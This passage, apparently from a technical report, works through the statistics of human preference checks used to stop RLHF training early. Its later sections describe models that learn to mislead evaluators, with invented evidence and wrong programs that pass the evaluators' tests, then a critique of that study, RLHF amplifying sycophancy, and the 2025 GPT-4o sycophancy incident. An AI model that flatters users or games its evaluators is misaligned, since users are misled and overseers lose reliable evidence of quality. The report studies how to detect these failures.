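At step 500, a check is less than twice as likely to stop the run when there has been a real fall as when there has been none. It therefore gives the developer very little information, though it costs as much as any other check.

The next table compares plans with the same two votes per step and the same rate of false stops as before. Each plan uses separate tests, and the peak falls at a random time between two checks.

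| Plan | Average delay, sudden fall to 45% | Average delay, gradual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 200 votes every 100 steps | 760 steps | 445 steps |
| 400 votes every 200 steps | 440 steps | 420 steps |
| 800 votes every 400 steps | 310 steps | 445 steps |
| 1,600 votes every 800 steps | 410 steps | 590 steps |

For a sudden fall, 800 votes is clearly the best size in the table. For a gradual fall, 400 votes is slightly better than 800, and the first three plans differ by only about 6%. Small checks do better here because the fall keeps growing until even they can detect it. Very large checks still do badly because the developer has to wait so long between them.

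In a gradual decline, the margin grows with the square of the time since the peak. The smallest margin a check can detect is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of votes per check. The time until a fall becomes detectable is therefore proportional to n^(−1/4), so doubling the votes per check shortens it by only 16%.

The average delay is roughly the time until the fall becomes detectable plus half the gap between checks:

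delay ≈ kn^(−1/4) + h/2

where k is a constant. If the developer buys v votes per step, n equals vh. Substituting this and setting the derivative to zero gives

h = ½kn^(−1/4)

The best gap between checks is half the time it takes for a fall to become detectable. In the example, a check of 400 votes at the 1% level has about 80% power 400 steps after the peak, so by this rule, checks should be 200 steps apart, as in the best plan in the table.

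This doesn't justify a long wait before the first check. The legal model described earlier lost much of its accuracy within 45 steps. A developer worried about such a collapse could run a few small checks early, then larger ones when a moderate decline becomes more likely.

### What EvalStop found

In the simulation described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop at five evaluation intervals, stopping a run after two consecutive declines. About 60% of the RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then got worse, while the others kept improving.

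The next table shows how much of the planned compute the rule saved. The last column gives the number of votes each full run would need if every evaluation were a human check of 280 votes.

| Interval between evaluations, as a share of training | Planned compute saved | Evaluations in a full run | Votes at 280 per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% | 20 | 5,600 |
| 10% | 14.8% | 10 | 2,800 |
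| 15% | 9.9% | 6 | 1,680 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 5 | 1,400 |
| 30% | 0.7% | 3 | 840 |

More frequent evaluation clearly helped, but the experiment didn't hold the total amount of evaluation fixed. The 5% interval used almost seven times as many evaluations as the 30% interval, each with the same amount of noise. A developer therefore can't tell from these results whether 20 small checks are better than 3 large ones.

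The stopping rule also partly explains the poor result from checking every 30% of training. Evaluations took place at 30%, 60% and 90% of training, and most deteriorating runs would show a decline only at 90%. The rule requires two declines, which few of these runs could show before training ended.

Some of the saving at the 5% interval seems to have come from stopping healthy runs, or from stopping deteriorating runs before they peaked. If it had all come from deteriorating runs, those runs would have stopped after about 60% of training on average, before their average peak at 65%. Zhang and colleagues report error rates only for the 15% interval.

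Compute savings can be misleading for the same reason. A rule that halted every RLHF run halfway through saved 46.5% of planned compute, far more than EvalStop, but it also ended the healthy ones early.

### How many declines should stop a run?

At the 15% interval, the simulated workload contained about 92 deteriorating runs. When a single decline was enough to halt a run, 127 runs were halted, so at least 35 of them were not deteriorating. Requiring two declines avoided most of these errors, but requiring three halted only 57 runs and so missed more than a third of the deteriorating ones.

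The number of consecutive declines required to stop training should be chosen together with the interval between checks. With checks every 15% of the run, three consecutive declines take up to 45% of the run after the score peaks, and few runs in the simulation had that much training left. With checks every 5%, the same rule would take at most 15% of the run.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise in the evaluation scores. If we treat the scores as win rates near 50%, noise with a standard deviation of σ matches the sampling error from 0.25/σ² votes, so 0.05 corresponds to 100 votes and 0.03 to about 280.

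| Noise (standard deviation) | Equivalent votes per check | Deteriorating runs halted | Healthy RLHF runs halted | Halted runs that were deteriorating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 98% | 4% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 89% | 11% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 77% | 18% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 70% | 22% | 81% |

The figures for healthy RLHF runs include a correction. Zhang and colleagues describe their false-positive rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs halted. By that definition, a rule that halts every RLHF run should have a rate of 100%, but they report 64.5%. Their rate must also count other kinds of jobs, which that rule doesn't halt. Dividing by 0.645 gives the rate among healthy RLHF runs. With the default settings, this raises the rate from the 1.5% reported earlier to about 2.3%.

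Even after this correction, 100 votes per check seem to work remarkably well, although the earlier calculations suggest they can reliably detect only a collapse. The simulated scores did collapse, by 0.10 to 0.30. If the scores are read as win rates, they fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, two to six times as much as a fall from 50% to 45%.

The training curves were also synthetic. Zhang and colleagues modeled the deteriorating runs on the results of Gao and colleagues, and they say the main thing missing is a test on real training records. They also assumed that the noise was independent from one evaluation to the next. If every check uses the same small group of raters or the same prompts, the errors may be correlated, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to cause more false stops.

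The simulation also had no runs whose quality leveled off without falling. Every healthy run kept improving, which makes two declines in a row unlikely. But if three checkpoints are equally good, their measured scores are equally likely to appear in any of six orders, one of which is a steady decline, so the rule would stop the run one time in six. The chance rises to 52% over six equally good checkpoints and 77% over ten.

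Collecting more votes doesn't reduce these rates, because the rule treats a decline of 0.1 points the same as a decline of 10. Requiring three declines in a row lowers the chance that any four equally good checkpoints trigger a stop to 1 in 24, but it delays the response to a real fall. It is better to collect new votes after two declines, comparing the current checkpoint directly with the best earlier one, and to stop only if those votes show a fall.

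## How far can cheaper signals reduce the human comparisons needed?

Cheaper signals can show when a human check is worth paying for, which may cut the number of checks by half or more. They can also make each check more precise, although AI judges have saved only about 6% to 25% of the votes in comparisons between pairs of models. Both uses still require fresh human votes, because training can make the signals less reliable.

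### Checking rarely until a fall seems likely

A fixed schedule takes no account of what earlier checks found. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, propose a rule that does. It tracks p, the probability that a change has already happened, and compares it with two thresholds, B and a higher one, A:

- If p is below B, skip the next observation.
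- If p is between B and A, take the next observation.
- If p is above A, stop and declare a change.

In a training run, each observation is a human check. Let λ be the chance that a fall begins during one interval between possible checks. Even when the developer skips a check, p grows:

new p = p + (1 − p)λ

After a check, the developer multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the same likelihood ratio as in Wald's test.

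Suppose the intervals are 100 steps long, λ is 5%, B is 20% and A is 95%. Each check uses 200 votes to test for a fall to 45%. Starting from zero, p passes 20% after five intervals, so the first check comes at the end of the sixth, when p is 26%. The result determines how long the developer waits for the next check.

| Win rate in the first check | p after the check | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6% | Five intervals later |
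| 50% | 12% | Three intervals later |
| 45% | 50% | One interval later |

Four consecutive results of 45% would raise p to 96% and stop the run. If every check came out even, the developer would pay for five checks over 20 intervals instead of one at every interval.

The upper threshold keeps the probability of a false stop below 1 − A, or 5% here, provided the assumptions about λ and the votes are right. The rule also assumes that a fall will come eventually, so this probability can exceed 5% if many runs would never peak.

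In simulations with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, Banerjee and Veeravalli skipped up to 25% of the observations before the change with almost no extra delay in detecting it. Accepting 10% more delay let them skip up to 70%. The simulated change was one standard deviation, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 45% in checks of 100 votes. In a later survey, they more cautiously report that, at moderate false-alarm rates, observations can be cut by more than half with at most 10% more delay than when every observation is taken.

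Skipping too many observations can delay detection. In one simulation, the change came after 100 intervals on average. The rule took a tenth as many observations before the change as full sampling, but its average delay in detecting the change was about 250 intervals. The rule's advantage over skipping observations at random also shrinks as changes become more likely in each interval. A training run with only 20 possible checks may therefore save less than a factory or sensor network that runs for months.

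Starting with p at zero also leaves the run unchecked while p grows. Scheduling one early check regardless of p is safer, because quality could collapse quickly.

The developer may have no good estimate of λ. For that case, Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version based on the CUSUM, which uses the strength of the evidence against a change to decide how long to pause observation. A convincing win for the current checkpoint would lead to a longer pause than a narrow win would.

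Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, studies a more flexible problem, where the decision maker chooses among several waiting times after each observation. The total penalty includes false alarms, delay and measurement. If the change is permanent and equally likely to begin in each period, then under mild conditions on the penalties and observations, the best policy is to observe again sooner when the change is more likely to have happened.

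With possible waits of 400, 200 and 100 steps, the developer needs only three thresholds, two to choose between the waits and one to decide when to stop, and can set them by simulation. The result supports checking more often as the evidence of a fall grows, but it doesn't show how much a particular training run would save.

### Signals that could bring a check forward

Cheaper measurements can also change p between human checks. Suppose that in earlier runs, an alarm sounded in 20% of intervals before quality began to fall and in 60% of intervals afterwards. An alarm triples the odds that quality has begun to fall. If p was 10%, it rises to 25%, which is enough to trigger a check when B is 20%. An interval without an alarm halves the odds, which would lower p from 10% to about 5%.

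KL distance costs almost nothing to track, but it only measures how far the model has moved, so it can't replace asking people whether they like the result. The work of Gao and colleagues supports using it to space the human checks, because the share of its gain that a model loses depends on how far it has gone past the peak in percentage terms. A developer could run a check each time d, the square root of the KL distance, grows by 25% (a 56% increase in the KL distance itself). About seven checks would cover a run from a KL distance of 10 to one of 200. By the first check after the peak, the model would have lost at most 2.9% of its gain. A check of ordinary size probably couldn't confirm such a small fall without a later one.

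A fixed KL limit is harder to justify, because the KL distance at which performance peaks depends on the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared training against one reward model with training against five. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which substantially reduced performance. Two cautious ways of combining five models prevented it with a coefficient of 0.01.

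Disagreement among reward models is a more direct sign that outputs have become unusual. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. When they trained a language model to raise the average of the five scores, their variance rose about threefold with clean labels and 2.5-fold when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

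This makes disagreement a plausible trigger, but Coste and colleagues didn't test whether it rises before the peak or what level should prompt a check. Five models built from the same base model and data can also make the same mistake and agree on a bad output.

Disagreement among reward models is a much less useful warning if training also uses it. When Coste and colleagues subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the reward, the variance across the ensemble rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. Without a KL penalty, this method still left some overoptimization, so quality can fall with little increase in disagreement. A developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should keep at least some of the reward models out of training.

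An AI judge's win rate looks most like the quantity the developer cares about, and the judge can compare thousands of outputs. But its mistakes shrink the change it is supposed to detect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship between a judge's win rate and the true one:

judge's win rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true win rate + (1 − q₀)

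Here q₁ is the chance that the judge is right when the current checkpoint wins, and q₀ is the chance that it is right when the checkpoint loses. If both are 70%, a true fall in the win rate from 50% to 45% appears as a fall from 50% to 48%. Detecting it takes about 3,900 verdicts instead of 618, which is affordable if software supplies them.

The larger problem is that q₁ and q₀ can change during the run. The direct evidence for this trigger is also mixed. *AutoRule* reported declines in two methods using frequent automatic checks, but the decline in *AlpacaFarm* disappeared when GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts. The judge should at least be a different model from the one that supplied the reward.

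All three signals can miss a fall, so it is safer to use them to bring a check forward than to put one off indefinitely. The developer can still use fewer votes by scheduling fewer routine checks and adding more when the signals suggest a fall.

### A small screen followed by a larger check

Confirming a failed check with a second, larger batch of votes can limit the cost of false alarms, as suggested earlier, and can also reduce the total number of votes. If the second batch uses new prompts, outputs and votes, the chance of a false stop is the product of the two checks' significance levels, and the overall power is the product of their powers.

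Suppose the developer plans ten checks and allows each a 0.5% chance of a false stop, as in the earlier correction for repeated checks. A single test then needs 1,168 votes to detect a fall to 45% with 80% power. This two-stage design has the same error rates:

1. Collect 400 votes. If the current checkpoint wins more than 191, continue training.
2. Otherwise, collect 1,100 new votes. Stop the run if the current checkpoint wins 517 or fewer.

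The first stage has a 20% significance level and 88% power. The second has a 2.5% level and 91% power.

| True win rate of the current checkpoint | Chance of needing the second stage | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 3% | 440 |
| 50% | 20% | 620 |
| 45% | 88% | 1,360 |

A run with no change uses about 6,200 votes over ten checks instead of 11,680. Wald's test would need only about 3,100, but the two-stage design never needs more than two batches or 1,500 votes per check, so it is easier to arrange with a pool of raters. Its disadvantage is the wait for a second batch when quality has fallen.

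An AI judge could replace the first batch and save those 400 votes as well. But if it didn't detect the fall, no person would see the outputs, so the developer would still need to start some checks with human votes.

### Correcting human votes with AI verdicts

AI verdicts can also improve the estimate from the human votes a developer buys. Some of the error in a human check comes from which prompts and outputs happen to be chosen. If an AI judge compares every output in a much larger pool, the developer can use its verdicts to check whether the pairs shown to people happened to favor one checkpoint.

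Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, apply a standard statistical method, called control variates, to this problem. The developer asks the AI judge about every pair in the pool and asks people about a random sample of those pairs. The corrected win rate is

corrected rate = H − b(J − M)

H is the human win rate in the sample, J is the judge's win rate on the same sample, and M is the judge's win rate across the whole pool. The coefficient b sets the size of the correction.

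The judge can be badly biased without biasing the result. The sample is random, so J and M have the same expected value, and their difference is zero on average for any fixed b. Any bias toward one checkpoint affects both and cancels out.

To find the best b, write z for a single human vote and j for the judge's verdict on the same pair. If the pool is so large that M has almost no error, the variance per vote is

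Var(z) − 2b Cov(z, j) + b² Var(j)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = Cov(z, j) / Var(j)

Substituting this back leaves a variance of

(1 − ρ²) Var(z)

where ρ is the correlation between human votes and AI verdicts. The number of votes needed is proportional to the variance, so the judge cuts it by a share ρ².

If both win rates are near 50%, the correlation ρ is about 2A − 1, where A is now the share of single human votes that match the judge's verdict. A judge that matches 68% of votes therefore has a correlation of 0.36. Using it reduces the number of human votes needed by 0.36², or 13%, so a check that needed 618 votes would need about 540.

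Here is how the correction could change a decision. People compare 500 pairs from a pool of 10,000 and choose the current checkpoint 46.2% of the time. The judge chooses it in 46% of the same pairs, but in 49% of the whole pool. The sample was therefore somewhat unfavorable to the current checkpoint. With b at 0.36, the corrected win rate is

46.2 − 0.36 × (46 − 49) ≈ 47.3%

The correction also reduces the standard error from 2.24 to 2.09 points, or to slightly above 2.09 once the limited size of the pool is included. A one-sided 5% test on the raw votes would stop the run, because 46.2% is just below the threshold of 46.3%. The correction raises the threshold to 46.6%, but the corrected estimate is above it, so the run continues.

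The pool needs to be much larger than the human sample. If people judge a fraction f of it, the saving falls from ρ² to ρ²(1 − f). If they judge 500 of 10,000 pairs, the developer keeps 95% of the saving, but if they judge 500 of 1,000, the developer keeps only half.

### What the correction saves in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured ρ² on existing human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. They calculated it for each pair of models with at least 100 votes and averaged the results. The judges included GPT-4 and three smaller reward models. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the reward models on human votes, each time leaving out every comparison that involved the model under evaluation.

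| Judge | Saving on Chatbot Arena | Saving on MT-Bench | Votes in place of 618, at the Arena saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 567 |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% | 552 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% | 543 |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% | 543 |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% | 512 |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% | 465 |

Fine-tuning gave the largest gains, and a developer could fine-tune on votes from earlier runs. A small reward model was about as useful as GPT-4, so the verdicts needn't be expensive.

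When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from these votes, the errors were almost exactly what the predicted savings implied. But the test treated each set of existing votes as the full population, so the judge's overall win rate had no error. A real check has to estimate that rate from a limited pool, so it would save slightly less.

The savings could also be smaller for neighboring checkpoints, whose similar outputs make human choices harder to predict.

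Disagreement among people limits how many votes any judge can save. A judge has only the prompt and the two outputs to go on, so it can predict only the variation in votes that comes from them. Near a 50% win rate, that share of the variation is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate between two people. Even a perfect judge can therefore save at most 44% of single votes when people agree 72% of the time, and 30% when they agree 65% of the time.

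The money saved depends mostly on the price of a vote. Cutting 12.2% from a 618-vote check avoids about 75 votes. This saves $23 at the earlier price for short answers, which is probably less than the cost of the staff time needed to set up the correction. For long professional work at $86 a vote, it saves about $6,500. However, Zhou and colleagues' results come from chat, and a judge might be less useful on specialist work.

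### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) generalizes this idea. It uses a small set of human labels to correct a model's predictions for a larger set of examples. For a win rate, the original version takes the judge's win rate and adds the average difference between people and the judge. This is the formula above with b fixed at 1, apart from a small difference in how it divides the data.

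Fixing b at 1 can make the estimate worse than one from human votes alone. If the human and AI win rates are both near 50%, it multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, that factor is 1.28, so the developer would need 28% more human votes than with no judge. Fixing b at 1 helps in that case only if the judge matches more than 75% of human votes.

A later version, PPI++, chooses the coefficient from the data, as the control-variate method does. Xu and Sun (2026) note in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that its gains are often small in practice. One reason is that a judge may be informative on some examples and misleading on others. They construct a case in which these effects cancel, so the overall correlation is zero and PPI++ does not reduce the variance. In that case, using the predictions for only half of the examples does reduce it.

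A stop check could, for example, use the judge on coding prompts but not on poetry. The developer should choose the prompt types using earlier votes, because testing many subsets on the current votes can produce a correlation by chance.

Lee and colleagues study another correction, which uses human votes only to measure how often the judge is right about wins and losses. It then estimates the true win rate by rearranging the earlier formula:

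true win rate = (judge's win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models made this method more precise than using the same number of human votes directly. Stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. If q₁ and q₀ are equal and the true win rate is 50%, the judge must match people more than 85% of the time for the method to help. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

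The control-variate method is better suited to a stop check because it keeps the direct evidence from the human votes. If the judge is weak, b is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the ordinary win rate.

### Can an AI judge save more than half the votes?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The proof covers yes-or-no scores and random samples. It assumes

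0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true score ≤ evaluated model's score

Under this condition ρ² is at most 0.5, so even an unlimited number of AI verdicts helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

The condition makes sense for questions with correct answers, where the model's score is its accuracy. If a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge would answer 85%, the limit applies. When two checkpoints are compared, the score is a win rate, which measures how they compare with each other, not how capable either is. At a win rate of 50%, the condition holds only for a judge that agrees with people exactly half the time, and at 45% it can't hold for any judge.

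The theorem therefore doesn't set a limit for most stop checks. Current judges still save well under half the votes, because the fraction saved near a 50% win rate is (2A − 1)².

| Share of human votes the judge matches | Largest saving in votes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 68% | 13% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 85% | 49% |

These figures assume that the judge only picks a winner. The savings can be somewhat larger if the judge also reports its confidence. Dorner and colleagues found that using a model's probabilities instead of its single answer consistently increased the savings on a multiple-choice benchmark.

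A high agreement rate can also mislead if one side usually wins. If the current checkpoint beats the starting model 90% of the time, a judge that always chooses the current checkpoint agrees with 90% of human votes, but its verdicts have no value as a correction because they never vary.

On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using GPT-4's verdicts could nearly halve the human labels needed for some models. Zhou and colleagues found a reduction of only 11.9% with the same judge and benchmark. Much of the gap probably arises because Dorner and colleagues pooled each model's results against all its opponents, so the judge's ability to identify weak opponents added to the measured reduction.

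Suppose a model wins 90% of comparisons with weak opponents and 10% with strong ones, and faces each kind equally often. A judge that reproduces those two rates, but can't tell which individual answers people prefer, would still have a ρ² of 0.41. A stop check uses only one opponent, so the lower figure is the better guide.

### Adding more judges

Asking several AI judges helps less than asking the same number of independent judges would, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Based on whether each judge chose the correct label, the 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes.

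They also measured how closely the panel's answers matched the full spread of human answers. By that measure, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per question. They estimated that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise this to at most about 4 labels.

The design-effect formula used earlier for human raters explains why. If 32 votes carry as much information as two independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.48, and adding more votes cannot raise the equivalent number of independent votes above about 2.1.

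Choosing less similar judges works better than adding more judges. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with less similar ones raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. The tasks judged didn't involve choosing between two responses, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a stop check.

### Why every check needs fresh human votes

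A reward model's mistakes affect the model being trained, whereas a judge's mistakes in an ordinary evaluation don't affect the model being tested. If the reward model and the AI judge both favor long or confident answers, training makes such answers more common, and the judge prefers the current checkpoint more often while people prefer it less often.

In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the reward model's agreement fell from 75.9% to 58.1% on unfamiliar responses. Near a 50% win rate, that drop would cut the saving in human comparisons from about 27% to 3%, so a correction that was useful early in the run could save almost nothing later.

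Correcting new AI verdicts with human votes from an earlier check can hide a fall in the human win rate, even if the judge's accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of wins and 70% of losses, the rates Lee and colleagues used in their simulations. At the previous check, the current checkpoint won 55% of human votes and 63% of the judge's verdicts, so the developer subtracts 8 points from the judge's new result.

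At the next check, the true win rate is 45% and the judge's is 57%. Subtracting the old 8 points gives 49%, so a serious fall looks like almost no change. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in PPI when the win rate differed between the human-labeled data and the new data. Their own formula gives the correct 45% here, because it depends only on the judge's error rates.

But training can change those rates too. If the newer outputs are more persuasive to the judge and it now correctly identifies only 60% of their losses, the win rate it reports for the newer checkpoint rises to 62.5%. Lee and colleagues' formula, using the old error rates, corrects this to 54%. The developer would conclude that the checkpoint had improved, even though people prefer the older one by 10 percentage points.

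A fresh random sample of human votes prevents both errors. If the developer recalculates b from those votes, a drop in the judge's accuracy reduces the saving but adds almost no bias. However, the developer still has to buy most of the human votes at every check.

For the same reason, the developer shouldn't set the number of votes from an old value of ρ. The developer could instead collect 400 votes first and estimate ρ from them. If ρ is 0.36, a check that would otherwise need 618 votes can end at about 540. If ρ has dropped to 0.1, the check needs almost all 618. With 400 votes, the estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.05, so planning for a somewhat lower value is sensible.

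The developer can use the same votes to check whether the judge's preferences and people's are diverging. At each check, the developer subtracts the human win rate from the judge's on the same pairs. With 500 votes and 68% agreement, this gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a change between two checks must reach about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. A growing gap is a reason to stop using that judge as a trigger and to do the next human check sooner.

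## When does an accurate preference measurement still give the wrong signal?

More votes reduce random error, including random disagreement among raters, but they don't reduce a bias that all the raters share. If training makes outputs worse in a way that people like or don't notice, a preference comparison can measure their preferences precisely and still lead the developer to continue training.

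### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose that well-informed raters with plenty of time would choose the current checkpoint in 45% of comparisons. The actual raters like its more confident tone, which raises its win rate by 6 points to 51%, so no number of votes from these raters will reveal that the checkpoint has got worse. The table shows the results of one-sided 5% tests as the number of comparisons grows.

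| Votes | Chance of stopping the run | Chance of wrongly ruling out a fall to 45% | Chance of a significant result in favor of the worse checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 33% | 7% |
| 618 | 2% | 91% | 13% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | Over 99% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Over 99% | 64% |

A check of 100 votes usually leaves the developer unsure, but a check of 10,000 will probably convince them that the worse checkpoint is better.

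A bias smaller than the fall hides only part of it. If the fall is δ and the bias is b, the margin in the votes is δ − b, and the number of votes needed grows by a factor of (δ/(δ − b))². For a 5-point fall, a 1-point bias raises the requirement from 618 votes to 966, and a 3-point bias to 3,864.

Recruiting more raters averages out their individual quirks but not a taste they share. Yang and colleagues point out that pooled comparisons converge on the correct ranking only if raters favor the better output on average and judge independently enough.

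In a direct comparison, a bias that helps both checkpoints equally cancels out. Training can make it unequal, because the reward model learns from people with similar tastes to those who vote in the check. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. At first, training changes that share in proportion to the covariance between agreement and reward, which is

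p(1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not agreeing)

If raters' bias gives a higher average reward to responses that agree with the user, training makes those responses more common. The same bias can then raise the newer checkpoint's win rate.

### Length and formatting

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models on human feedback, and the models learned to write longer summaries, which labelers preferred. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and the supervised model of the same size. Controlling for length lowered the feedback models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, although the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time.

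A 5-point effect is large enough to hide a fall to 45%. Longer summaries may deserve some of that advantage because they can cover more of the original post. Whether the rest is bias depends on how much the developer values brevity.

Yang and colleagues tested how document length affects lawyers' judgments. In each pair, they kept the better document and had a model rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, so that it was longer by about the same number of words. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. The better document's win rate dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%.

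If reversing the lengths only reversed the effect of length, then length originally contributed half of that drop, or 13.3 points, which is about 66% of the better document's original 20.3-point lead over an even split. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%, and the rewriting may have changed more than length. Even so, length clearly influenced these raters despite their professional expertise.

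Formatting may also affect votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare anonymous models. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, after accounting for length, vocabulary and which models wrote the answers. For two otherwise equal answers, that is a win rate of about 52.6%. This doesn't show that bold text caused the wins, and clear formatting may be part of a better answer.

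### When raters miss the errors

People may also approve worse outputs because they can't find what is wrong with them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged models' outputs before and after the models' training. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs.

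For each task, evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had reference answers and full test suites, so they could measure how often the evaluators were wrong.

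| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

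Correctness barely changed, so a developer who tracked approval would have seen an improvement that wasn't real. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators made no less effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

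Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it.

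They reran one of the two question-answering setups with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still didn't exploit the reward as the original had. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two setups.

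Wen's team argued that cutting inputs is common in training software, in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers without time to check long sources.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the evaluators still approved more outputs after the faulty training than before it. A developer would hope to catch a fault in the training setup with a human check like this one. The evaluators judged one output at a time, so the figures don't translate directly into win rates.

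### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the decision in more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

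Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The measures included ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results suggested that users liked the update, and the company's automated evaluations also looked good.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users, and it released the update because of the user results.

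OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- offer some users an optional early trial
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback

OpenAI published no sample sizes or win rates, so outsiders can't calculate the power of its A/B test. But low power probably wasn't the main problem. If users liked the update in the short term, a larger test of the same kind would only have made the positive result more certain.

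### Rare failures hidden in an average

Suppose a checkpoint is as good as the best earlier one, except that it gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 200. Even if raters reject every dangerous answer, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49.75%. Detecting that drop takes about 247,000 votes.

Seeing the failure at least once is much easier. In n randomly chosen prompts, the chance is

1 − 0.995^n

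| Prompts | Chance that the failure appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 618 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Raters have this chance of finding the failure only if they recognize it when they see it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. If raters recognize only half of the dangerous answers, the chance of finding at least one across 618 prompts drops to 79%.

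An ordinary vote also doesn't record why an output lost. Adding a box where raters can report a serious problem takes little effort and lets the developer investigate a single case that wouldn't be noticeable in the average.

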